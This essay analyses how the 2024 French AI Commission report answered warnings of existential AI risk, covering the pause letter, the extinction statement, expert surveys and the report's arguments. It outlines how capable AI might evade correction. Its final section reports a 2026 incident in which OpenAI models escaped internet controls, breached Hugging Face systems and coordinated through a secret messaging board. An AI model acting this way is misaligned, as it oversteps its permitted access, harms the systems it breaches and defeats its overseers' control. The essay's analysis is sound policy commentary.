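# How the 2024 French AI Commission report argued against existential AI risk

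## The Commission and the debate it joined

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) is a report to the French government on what the country should do about artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns money, training, computing power and data. In a few pages, the Commission also considers whether AI could bring about the end of humanity, and tells readers not to be afraid. This short passage mattered because France was due to host the next in-person international summit on AI safety, and the Commission's members included the chief AI scientist of Meta and a founder of the French AI company Mistral.

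### A committee on generative AI

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, launched the Commission on 19 September 2023. It began as a committee on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request, which ChatGPT had made familiar over the previous ten months. In the press release *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023), Borne's office gave the members six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national AI strategy, whose first phase dated from 2018. Her office raised questions about ethics, the economy, productivity, work, the organisation of companies, and the industrial and digital sovereignty of states. Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation and one of the two chairs, promised in the same release to examine employment, growth and inequality, and to ask how France could close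 the gap with American and Chinese investment.

According to the Commission's summary of its mandate, the government wanted it to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Neither that phrase nor the press release includes a request to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. The members addressed the subject anyway, presumably because the public debate in 2023 had made it hard to avoid.

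Aghion's co-chair was Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The other thirteen members came from companies, research, law, consulting and a trade union, and sat in a personal capacity. Supported by fifteen rapporteurs, the Commission met in plenary session 23 times and heard some 600 experts and stakeholders. It also ran an online consultation, which drew 6,917 responses between mid-December 2023 and mid-January 2024, but cautioned that the participants did not fully represent the French population. The members gave the text their "general approval", and the Commission described its recommendations as a majority consensus, so one cannot assume that all fifteen members agreed with every sentence, including those about extinction.

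The Commission gave its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, a few days before the deadline. It made 25 recommendations. SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from the Sorbonne's AI centre, lists seven of them as priorities, from a national training plan to a diplomatic initiative on the governance of AI. The plan would cost about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending. The itemised total is €27 billion, of which 45% goes to technological and industrial investment, 35% to AI in public services, and 1% to French, European and global governance. Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions to members of parliament on 26 March, according to the Sénat's *Présentation des conclusions de la Commission de l'IA* (2024).

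### What some researchers feared

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its future. This includes a world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The fear is of a loss that nobody can reverse, but loss of control need not be existential. A company might lose control of a program for an afternoon and then regain it.

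The fear starts with how engineers build these systems. They train a system on data instead of writing rules for it to follow. The Commission explained in its introduction that it picks up statistical relationships from the data, with "no explicit human instruction" behind what it has learned. Developers decide what the training rewards, but they do not directly set the goal that the finished system will pursue, and the two can differ. In a weak system, the difference shows up as a bad answer or odd behaviour, and somebody fixes it.

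Suppose that the system plans, writes software and persuades people far better than its overseers do, and that it pursues a goal they never intended. Most goals are easier to reach with more money and computing power, and nearly all are harder to reach once the system is switched off. A system good at finding ways to reach its goal could therefore end up gathering resources and evading correction, even if it had no hatred of humans. If it were competent enough, people might find out too late to do anything about it.

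This argument is conditional. It doesn't establish that any existing system is capable enough, or when one might be. A sceptic can deny that machines will become that capable, or accept that they will but argue that engineers will notice a wrong goal while they can still correct it. Catastrophe could also occur without an unintended goal, if people deliberately used a capable system to build weapons or attack infrastructure.

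### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Books and papers had set out the argument for years. In the spring of 2023 two short public texts carried it into the newspapers.

The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and known as the pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them, so that any system built under the rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable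 doubt".

The letter's signatories raised several kinds of danger. They first asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate even the fulfilling jobs, then whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans, at the risk of "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Besides the pause, the signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

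Nine days later the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had drafted the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, among others. The pause would leave existing products alone and affect only the very few developers able to train larger models. Critics objected that a halt would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may prove uncontrollable. A year later, the Commission made the fear of falling behind central to its report.

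By 29 March, when Fortune reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute said that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed, and its page for the letter now shows 31,810 signatures. The institute admitted that someone had maliciously added false names to the early lists before it tightened its checks, and that not every signatory agreed with the whole text.

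The second text is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It became known as the extinction statement. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not specify a system, date or mechanism, or ask for any particular measure. The Center kept the statement brief on purpose, explaining in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted them to see how many others shared the concern.

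Because the statement said so little, it could attract people who would never have agreed on a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though a pause would have stopped their own laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A fourth laureate, Joseph Sifakis, signed from the French national research centre in Grenoble, so the concern had some support in France. In the release, the Center attributed the risk of extinction to "advanced, future AI systems", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to address AI's immediate harms and its possible threat to human existence together.

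IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reports that the statement had more than 350 signatures at launch. It notes that neither Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, nor any of Meta's leaders had signed. Less than four months later, Borne appointed LeCun to the Commission.

People chose whether to sign the statement, and nobody counted those who read it and declined, so the list of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers agreed with it, let alone how probable extinction is. It did show that some of the most accomplished people in the field took the risk of extinction seriously, so a government body writing about AI could no longer dismiss the worry as science fiction. The Commission responded to the warnings, though it conflated the two texts when it cited them.

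### The summit at Bletchley Park

Governments took up the subject on 1 and 2 November 2023, six weeks into the Commission's work, when the United Kingdom convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and France, agreed to a joint declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, deals chiefly with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The signatory governments saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and in "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic wording of the argument about wrong goals. They saw these risks partly because the models' capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. They acknowledged a potential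 for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to develop ways to test models and to support a network of safety research.

A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed the effort to understand the risks that certain frontier models could cause, according to the British government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). France agreed to host the next in-person summit. The British government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that French representatives joined a session on testing models on the second day of the 2023 summit, with companies including Meta and Mistral AI.

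The Commission wrote that discourses based on existential risk had prevailed at what it called the London summit, whereas France had recognised the risks and also stressed the benefits. That may describe the talks fairly, but it fits the agreed declaration less well. The declaration opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, gives a paragraph to matters such as bias and privacy before it discusses frontier AI, and contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". It does acknowledge the possibility of catastrophic harm, and France signed it four months before the Commission reported.

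### Where the report deals with catastrophe

The English edition has 126 pages and opens with a summary and an introduction. The first part, "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", answers twelve questions that ordinary citizens might ask, including whether AI concerns them, whether it will create or destroy jobs, whether it threatens artists, the quality of information or the planet, and whether there is a bubble. Each question gets a blunt reply of a line or two, followed by a few pages of explanation. The second part, "Humanism, sovereignty, responsibility", is the action plan. The recommendations follow, each with its cost.

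The Commission discusses catastrophe in four places in its report. In the executive summary, on page 6, it writes that today's systems will not lead to the end of humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some". The main discussion is in section 1.2, "Should we be afraid of AI?", on pages 29 to 31. There the Commission starts from the experts' warnings of 2023, compares AI with railways and electricity, and sorts the risks into those from imperfection, malicious use and effects on society as a whole. In section 1.12, on pages 63 and 64, it closes the first part of the report by asking whether to prepare for an AI "that's smarter than us". The practical measures are in section 2.3, where pages 111 to 119 cover international governance, including a proposed World AI Organization, and the means to evaluate AI systems.

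The Commission answers "No" to the question about fear, while calling for vigilance, and "Yes" to the question about smarter machines. More than thirty pages on growth, employment, culture, competition and the environment separate the two answers. The argument for existential risk is about what could happen if machines surpass people, so a reader has to compare the two sections to see what the Commission thought of it.

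The Commission held that no existing AI threatens humanity's survival, and it expected machines to surpass humans gradually "in many, many areas". It considered an existential threat still hypothetical and thought it might never materialise, but did not rule it out. The Commission said this possibility called for vigilance and the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, but could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

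## How the report presented the experts' warnings

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission began its discussion of whether to fear AI with experts' warnings. It wrote in section 1.2 that "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities" signed a declaration in spring 2023 that caused a stir. According to the Commission, they warned that "out-of-control AI" could wipe out humanity and that the world should rank this danger "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war. A footnote identifies the declaration as the pause letter of 22 March.

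### The mistaken footnote

The Commission confused the pause letter with the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety released ten weeks later. The Commission's summary describes the extinction statement. The pause letter did not mention pandemics or nuclear war, and it called for a halt to training, which the summary leaves out. Newspapers at the time distinguished the two. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), for example, describes "another group" putting its name to a new statement.

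The passage closely paraphrases the extinction statement. The signatories wanted the risk to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "On a par with" is a little stronger than "alongside", but the Center for AI Safety used the words "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its own press release headline. The Commission also added that the AI would be out of control. The statement does not specify a cause, and someone could have signed it with terrorists and an engineered virus in mind. The pause letter's signatories used "out-of-control" to describe the race between laboratories, so whoever drafted the passage may have drawn on both texts.

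The number 60 doesn't match the number of signatories to either text. Hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement at its launch, and more than a thousand had signed the pause letter within about a week. The Commission may have counted only the best-known names, but it didn't explain the figure.

Because of this mistake, a reader who follows the footnote finds a demand for a six-month halt and will naturally assume that the warning about extinction and the call to stop training are the same thing. That reader will also miss that the warning was signed by the heads of three leading laboratories, whose worry is harder to attribute to ignorance of the technology. Sixty experts and celebrities also sound like a much smaller group than several hundred people, most of whom the public had never heard of.

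The mistake does not affect the Commission's reasoning. The Commission reported the claim about extinction fairly, and the strength of its reply does not depend on how many people signed.

### From the warnings to the polls

After describing what the experts had said, the Commission turned to how the public felt. It wrote that people discussing AI focus as much on its dangers as on its benefits, and that often "it's the most extreme risks that are highlighted". It thought this influenced how people saw the technology, making them both fascinated by it and afraid of it.

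The report offered no evidence about the balance of coverage. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement for nearly the opposite reason. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it wanted to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks. The Center may have been right about the years before 2023, and the report about the months after. But how much attention a risk receives is a poor guide to its size.

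The Commission cited polls in which, one year after the launch of ChatGPT, 77% of French people called AI a real revolution but 68% thought its development should pause. Support for a pause was higher in China, at 79%, and in the United States, at 74%.

These figures come from two surveys by the polling company Ipsos. The 77% comes from an online survey of 1,000 people in France, carried out for the consultancy Sopra Steria in October and November 2023. The 68% comes from an earlier survey for the insurer AXA. According to the Mexican results sheet, Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2023* (2023), interviews ran from 10 May to 14 June. ChatGPT was then about six months old, and the extinction statement came out twenty days into the interviews. Respondents could have heard of the pause letter, but the poll can't show whether any warning changed their minds. Some of the alarm was older than the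 statement. On the day of its release, the Center for AI Safety could already cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

It is also unclear what the 68% were agreeing to. AXA (2023) describes the question in one place as being about a break in research into "AI and other disruptive technologies", and in another as being about AI alone. Ipsos, the pollster, writes in its own summary, *AXA Future Risks Report 2023* (2023), that most people believe AI research "should be halted". All three descriptions go far beyond the pause letter, which, as the Future of Life Institute had insisted, did not imply a ban on AI research in general. Somebody worried about losing a job could have said yes without thinking about extinction.

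The Commission did not mention other results from the same survey. AXA also questioned almost 3,500 risk experts from its own staff and professional networks, and 64% of them wanted a break, compared with 70% of the public. In France only 40% of the experts did, which would have helped the Commission's case. But when AXA asked people to rank future risks, the experts put AI fourth, up from fourteenth a year earlier, while the public put it eleventh. Among the experts who chose AI, the most common main worry was advanced AI as an existential threat, at 34%. These experts specialised in risk and insurance and had no particular knowledge of machine learning, but their answers make it hard to argue that only a public frightened by headlines feared extinction.

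### Trains and electricity

The Commission continued that "in this respect, the AI situation is not very original". All the technologies that revolutionised daily life had aroused fears, "some imaginary, others very real". People feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which never happened, but railways also brought accidents, some serious, and public authorities had to respond. Around 1900, people feared electrocution in the street, and the Commission printed an anti-electricity drawing from that year. It concluded that AI's risks also call for a response, which must be proportionate and "must not deprive us of the benefits". It added that since AI will be part of many different tools, a tool for healthcare needs different precautions from one for advertising.

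The comparison with railways is a sound argument against panic. People feared harmless features of new machines as well as dangerous ones, so their fear is weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. The history of railways can't show whether the fear of extinction from AI is unfounded, like the fear of going blind on a train, or justified, like the fear of a collision. Answering that requires examining how AI might cause extinction and what might prevent it.

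The choice of cases is also lopsided, because technologies that have revolutionised daily life are, by definition, ones that people kept. The comparison also needed technologies that society has paused. The pause letter, which the Commission cited by mistake, lists some in a footnote: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

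Past survival is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because any society able to look back over its inventions has survived all of them, however dangerous they were. Even setting this aside, the record is short. If twenty technologies had each carried a 5% chance of global disaster, the chance of coming through all twenty unharmed would be 0.95 to the power of twenty, or about 36%. A clean record of that length is therefore compatible with a 5% risk from the next invention.

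Governments made railways safer largely by learning from accidents. After a train crashed, inspectors worked out why, and later trains ran under better rules. This method works only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive and people can still correct the machine afterwards. People who fear losing control of a superhuman system doubt that either condition would hold.

A few pages earlier, the Commission had drawn a different lesson from electricity and the car. In its introduction, it asked who could have anticipated how far electricity would change the world, or that cars would harm the environment and reshape cities. It said it had "no crystal ball" and did not claim to be right where so many others had been wrong. That modesty is hard to reconcile with section 1.2, because if people in 1900 failed to foresee the car's most important effects, knowing that some of their fears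 were imaginary offers little reassurance.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war to make the case for acting early. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the conversations "that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He also took some encouragement from countries' success in cooperating to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Unlike a railway accident, a pandemic or a nuclear war can do enormous damage before anyone has time to learn from it, and no country can deal with it alone.

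These comparisons are also open to objection. Physicists could work out roughly what an atomic bomb would do, and doctors had centuries of epidemics to study, but nobody has a comparable theory or record for an AI catastrophe. Comparing AI to nuclear war assumes that the danger is enormous, which is the point in dispute. The comparison shows what sort of risk the signatories had in mind, but not how likely it is.

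The best defence of the Commission is that it meant the comparison with trains and electricity only as a starting point. Predictions that a new technology would ruin mankind have a poor record, so a government with no special insight into AI should begin by expecting no catastrophe, and should want specific evidence before it gives up large benefits. The Commission never inferred that AI was harmless, and it discussed the existential threat separately a page later. The comparison with railways is also right for many of AI's present faults. The Commission mentions an American lawyer who failed to notice that ChatGPT had supplied him with fictitious cases, an embarrassing mistake that other lawyers can learn from.

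All this seems right as far as it goes, but a starting point should shift when someone proposes a specific way things could go wrong. Researchers had proposed one: a capable system might pursue a goal its developers never intended. The Commission did not discuss this mechanism in section 1.2. It also did not cite any survey of AI researchers' estimates of the risk, although a very large one had just come out.

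### What AI researchers estimated

In January 2024, two months before the Commission reported, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) presented the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in the autumn of 2023. It included three versions of a question about extinction, and each respondent saw at most one. Each version also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so the answers are about existential risk in the wider sense.

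| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the catastrophe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also found some support for the Commission's suspicion of popular fears. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding the research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though holding that view evidently doesn't rule out seeing a real chance of disaster.

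Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey, and those who did may have differed from the rest. They were experts in AI but were not known to be skilled at forecasting. The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. The median estimate was higher for a catastrophe caused by people failing to control AI than for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. The 5% figure is therefore not a reliable measurement of the danger. The survey is better evidence about opinion in the field, where it was common to believe that AI had an appreciable chance of causing a catastrophe.

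That opinion also predated the publicity of 2023. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Grace and colleagues found the same median in 2023 when they asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The 2023 headlines may have influenced public opinion, but they can't explain a figure that researchers gave seven years earlier.

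Later work has focused more on why experts disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known individuals, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a member of the Commission. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20%, at least a thousand times higher than LeCun's. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a permanent loss of power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, suggests another cause. Many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, too, those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Perhaps they had understood something the others had missed, but people who are already worried are also more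 likely to read about the subject. Neither survey settles which explanation is right.

Self-selection is even more obvious in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who chose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of the public, let alone of AI researchers. The organisers had also changed the question's wording and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number.

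## The claim that today's AI cannot end humanity

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission answered the warnings of 2023 without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. It made a claim about the machines of its own time. "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" comes directly under the question about fear on page 29. The reasoning follows on page 31, in four sentences at the end of a paragraph on systemic risks. As an argument, it goes like this:

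1. No AI can yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks.
2. Still less does any AI pose an existential threat to humanity as a whole.
3. These prospects are hypothetical and may never materialise.
4. They therefore cannot be the "alpha and omega" of the approach to AI, though they do call for vigilance.

The conclusion is weaker than the "No" at the top of the section, because someone could agree that extinction should not be the only concern of AI policy and still fear extinction.

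### Superiority in every task

The Commission's opening claim, that today's AI cannot end humanity, was true in March 2024, and the Commission had been careful about the evidence for it. Its introduction cited an experiment in which AI did better than 90% of human candidates on certain American bar exams, but warned against making too much of this because the questions might have been in the model's training data. A person who passes the exam probably also knows a good deal of other law, but the Commission saw no reason to draw the same conclusion from a language model's score.

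An AI system might threaten humanity without surpassing people at every task. The Commission joined its two claims with "let alone", which treats ending humanity as harder than beating people at everything. But a virus has no intelligence and can kill millions. An AI system that could break into computers, impersonate people and copy itself would be alarming even if it couldn't fold a shirt, and human accomplices could do some of what it couldn't. The danger depends on whether a system is good enough at the few things that allow irreversible damage, and whether people are good enough at stopping it. Conversely, a machine that surpassed people at every task would be no threat if it reliably did what they wanted.

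Still, the Commission's ordering has some merit. A machine that wiped out humanity would lose the people who run the power stations and build the chips, so to outlast them it would have to do nearly all of that work itself. People could also exploit any gap in its abilities. Both points make it less likely that a system with uneven abilities would cause extinction. They are less reassuring about a system that made no plans for its own survival, or about a permanent loss of human power, in which people might keep the power stations running for a system they no longer controlled.

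Most experts at the time would have accepted the Commission's conclusion about existing AI, even though the inference behind it was poor. The interim *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*, the French version of an international scientific report on advanced AI, appeared two months after the Commission's report. Its 75 contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. It said the general view was that existing general-purpose AI lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Some experts thought that efforts to build autonomous systems, able to plan and pursue goals, could lead to a loss of control if they succeeded. Experts disagreed about how plausible this was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The Commission made much the same judgement about existing systems, but all it said about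 the disagreement over future ones was that the danger was "hypothetical".

According to the *Rapport scientifique international*, developers had only a limited understanding of how their own models worked, and tests often missed dangers or misjudged abilities. The Commission could fairly have said that nobody had seen a sign that current AI could end humanity. Its claim that current AI "will not" do so was more definite than the available tests could justify, even if it was very probably right.

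### Present systems and future ones

The bigger difficulty is that the warnings were about systems that did not yet exist. Someone who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement could accept everything the Commission said about current AI and still believe that governments should have acted in 2023, because they expected the dangerous systems to come later.

The Commission's claim about today's AI is reassuring only if any danger will become visible while there is still time to act. The Commission came close to stating this premise when it asked for the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems "so as to anticipate the emergence of new risks". If evaluators can see a threat coming, and somebody then does something about it, a government can reasonably wait. The Commission didn't defend the premise in section 1.2, but it offered part of a defence thirty pages later,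 where it predicted that AI would improve gradually.

The Commission's other reason, that these prospects are hypothetical and may never materialise, applies to every disaster that has not yet happened. A meltdown at a given nuclear power station may never happen, but governments still require a containment building and an evacuation plan. The case for such precautions depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be and how much the precautions cost. A danger may never materialise whether its chance of occurring is 1% or 60%, and the Commission did not estimate how likely these prospects were.

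The Commission was more willing to act on uncertain prospects when they were good. It wrote that AI's effect on innovation "remains uncertain", but that if confirmed it could permanently raise the economy's growth rate, and it counted this among the gains that public policy should pursue. It is sensible to pursue a large benefit that may never arrive, and the same reasoning applies to guarding against a large loss.

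The phrase "these prospects" also covers both an AI that surpasses people at everything and one that threatens their existence. The Commission predicted in section 1.12 that machines would overtake people in more and more areas, so its doubts can't apply equally to both. To reassure a worried reader, it needed to explain why machines could become so capable without becoming more dangerous.

### The "alpha and omega" of AI policy

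None of the texts the Commission was answering made extinction the only concern of AI policy. The signatories of the extinction statement called it "a global priority" alongside others, and the Commission kept the word "a" when it paraphrased them. The pause letter's signatories and the Center for AI Safety's director had also raised more immediate harms. The Commission denied that extinction should be the only concern, but a government has to decide how much of its effort on AI should go to that risk, and the Commission's argument is compatible with either a third or a thousandth.

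Perhaps the Commission was objecting to emphasis, as it did with the summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers who spend two days on one danger have less time for the others. The Commission also had only six months, and the government had asked it for "operational, realistic and ambitious proposals". It listed harms that were already occurring, such as the reproduction of stereotypes, the disclosure of confidential information and the violation of intellectual property rights, and it saw AI opening up new possibilities for cyberattacks and disinformation. For several of these problems, a ministry could draft a rule or fund a remedy within a year, but there was no proven method for keeping a superhuman machine under control. A commission with limited time may reasonably focus on problems where its advice can make a difference.

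Members of parliament had much the same priorities. Aghion and Bouverot presented the report to them in March 2024, in a hearing that lasted an hour and a half. *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record kept by OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology, shows that members asked about investment, health data, faked videos, fraud, rural areas and energy. Nobody asked about extinction or about machines escaping human control. The closest question came from a senator, who asked whether AI might develop at the expense of human intelligence.

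The hearing also showed that the Commission had been stretched. Bouverot told the members that she and her colleagues regretted not dealing better with AI's environmental impact, which she called a major subject. Aghion thought it probably needed its own report. That impact is measurable and had its own chapter, yet it got less attention than the chairs wanted, so a short passage on extinction isn't a sign of bad faith.

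The Commission's lack of time excuses a short answer, but it doesn't excuse answering a warning about future systems with a claim about present ones. The Commission could have said in three sentences that the warning was about future systems, that experts disagreed about it, and that it had not had time to reach a view. Bouverot also gave the members a reason to take remote dangers seriously. Some risks of social networks were hypothetical when the first networks appeared. According to OPECST, she said that people had become aware of such risks only late, and that the challenge was to avoid repeating this with AI.

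### Machines that do not understand

The Commission also concluded that generative models "do not understand the meaning" of words, images or sound. This makes its reassurance more plausible, although the Commission never connected the two. In its introduction, it explained how a language model completes the phrase "France is a major". The model breaks the phrase into small units of text, gives a probability to each possible continuation, such as "country", "leader" or "player", then chooses one and repeats the process until the answer is complete. On this view, the meaning comes from people, who read more into a text the more it resembles one a person wrote.

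The Commission used the premise that the machine understands nothing to warn readers, sensibly, that a chatbot is not an encyclopedia. The premise also makes extinction sound far-fetched, because it's hard to see how a machine without understanding could work against anyone.

Whether the models understood anything was a more open question than the Commission suggested. Knowing that a model produces its answer one piece at a time, as people do when they speak, tells us little about how it arrives at the probabilities, which the Commission summarized only as "several technical steps". The *Rapport scientifique international* described most of a model's inner workings as inscrutable even to its developer. It also reported that researchers still disagreed over whether making models larger had brought progress on fundamental problems such as causal reasoning.

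"Understanding" could mean grasping what words mean, as a person does, or using information well enough to get results. A system needs only the second to be dangerous, even if the Commission was right that AI lacks the first. Deep Blue, one of the Commission's own examples from the history of AI, did not need to know what a game was to beat the world chess champion in 1997. Likewise, if a system can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, the damage is the same whether or not the word "money" means anything to the system.

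The premise that AI only imitates patterns is more helpful to the Commission as a claim about ability. Such a program should fail when it meets something new, and people should find it easy to outwit. Those weaknesses would protect people for as long as they lasted. But the Commission predicted in its executive summary that "in the months and years to come" models would be increasingly capable of reasoning and "of understanding the physical world around us". The limits of current models therefore did not answer concerns about later ones.

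A lack of understanding can make a system more dangerous. An engineer asked to cut a hospital's electricity bill knows, without being told, that the ventilators have to stay on. A system without this knowledge might lower the bill by turning them off. Early arguments about unintended goals often had this form, and they require the machine to be capable but not malicious.

### "Losing control" of the future

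The Commission's table of generative AI risks lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident", but the text of section 1.2 explains neither. Emergent behaviour usually means something a system does that nobody designed or predicted, and it is critical if safety depends on it. The *Rapport scientifique international* illustrates how a systemic accident could happen. If many banks or hospitals relied on the same few AI systems, a single bug could disrupt all of them at once.

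Critical emergent behaviour is the closest the section comes to the unintended goals that worried researchers. The Commission's text on the risks of imperfection covers wrong answers, such as a picture of a car without doors, and biased or false training data. It does not discuss what happens when a very capable system learns the wrong thing. The table shows that somebody on the Commission had thought of this problem, but it does not explain the Commission's view of it.

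The report's executive summary uses the words "losing control" to describe dependence on the United States and China. The Commission warned that France and Europe must meet the challenge of AI "or risk losing control of our future". Six pages later it explained that anyone who wants to control their future "cannot just use AI systems developed elsewhere". The French phrase is "maîtrise de notre avenir", which Senator Christine Lavarde quoted back to the two chairs at the hearing, as OPECST recorded. *Maîtrise* means mastery or command, and in this sense a country can lose it to a foreign company even if the company's software does exactly what the company wants.

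A country that depends on foreign AI can regain control by building its own, so the Commission recommended money, computing power, data and trained staff. People who fear a loss of control to machines use almost the same words for a different problem, which is that nobody in any country might be able to correct an AI system. The Commission's measures would not help with that, since a French model that evaded its developers would be as dangerous as an American one. Competition to catch up might also leave developers less time to check what they had built.

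The two kinds of control are related in one way that supports the Commission's case. A state with no laboratories or specialists of its own has to trust foreign companies' claims about what their systems can do, so some technical mastery is necessary for supervising AI, though not sufficient. The Commission could have used this argument to connect its main concern to the experts' warnings. Instead, the executive summary twice describes losing control of the future as a real danger, and both times it means losing out to other countries.

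### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily lost control of some of its own models during internal tests of their cybersecurity abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, and said the models were running under reduced safeguards. It described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

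OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) worked together through a secret messaging board.

The incident does not contradict the Commission's claim that the AI of 2024 would not end humanity, but it does count against the idea that an AI must surpass people at everything before it can be a serious problem. The agents needed to be good at finding weaknesses in computer systems and at working together, and their other abilities hardly mattered. The incident also shows how quickly a statement about present AI can go out of date. In 2024 the *Rapport scientifique international* found no clear evidence that general-purpose AI could automate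 sophisticated cybersecurity tasks.

The agents' apparent motive also bears on whether danger requires understanding or malice. In late July Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write his company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Nobody can directly observe a machine's intentions, and OpenAI had an interest in ruling out malice. But if the description is right, it fits the argument about unintended goals quite closely. The models had a task, and breaking into another company's systems appeared to be a way to complete it.

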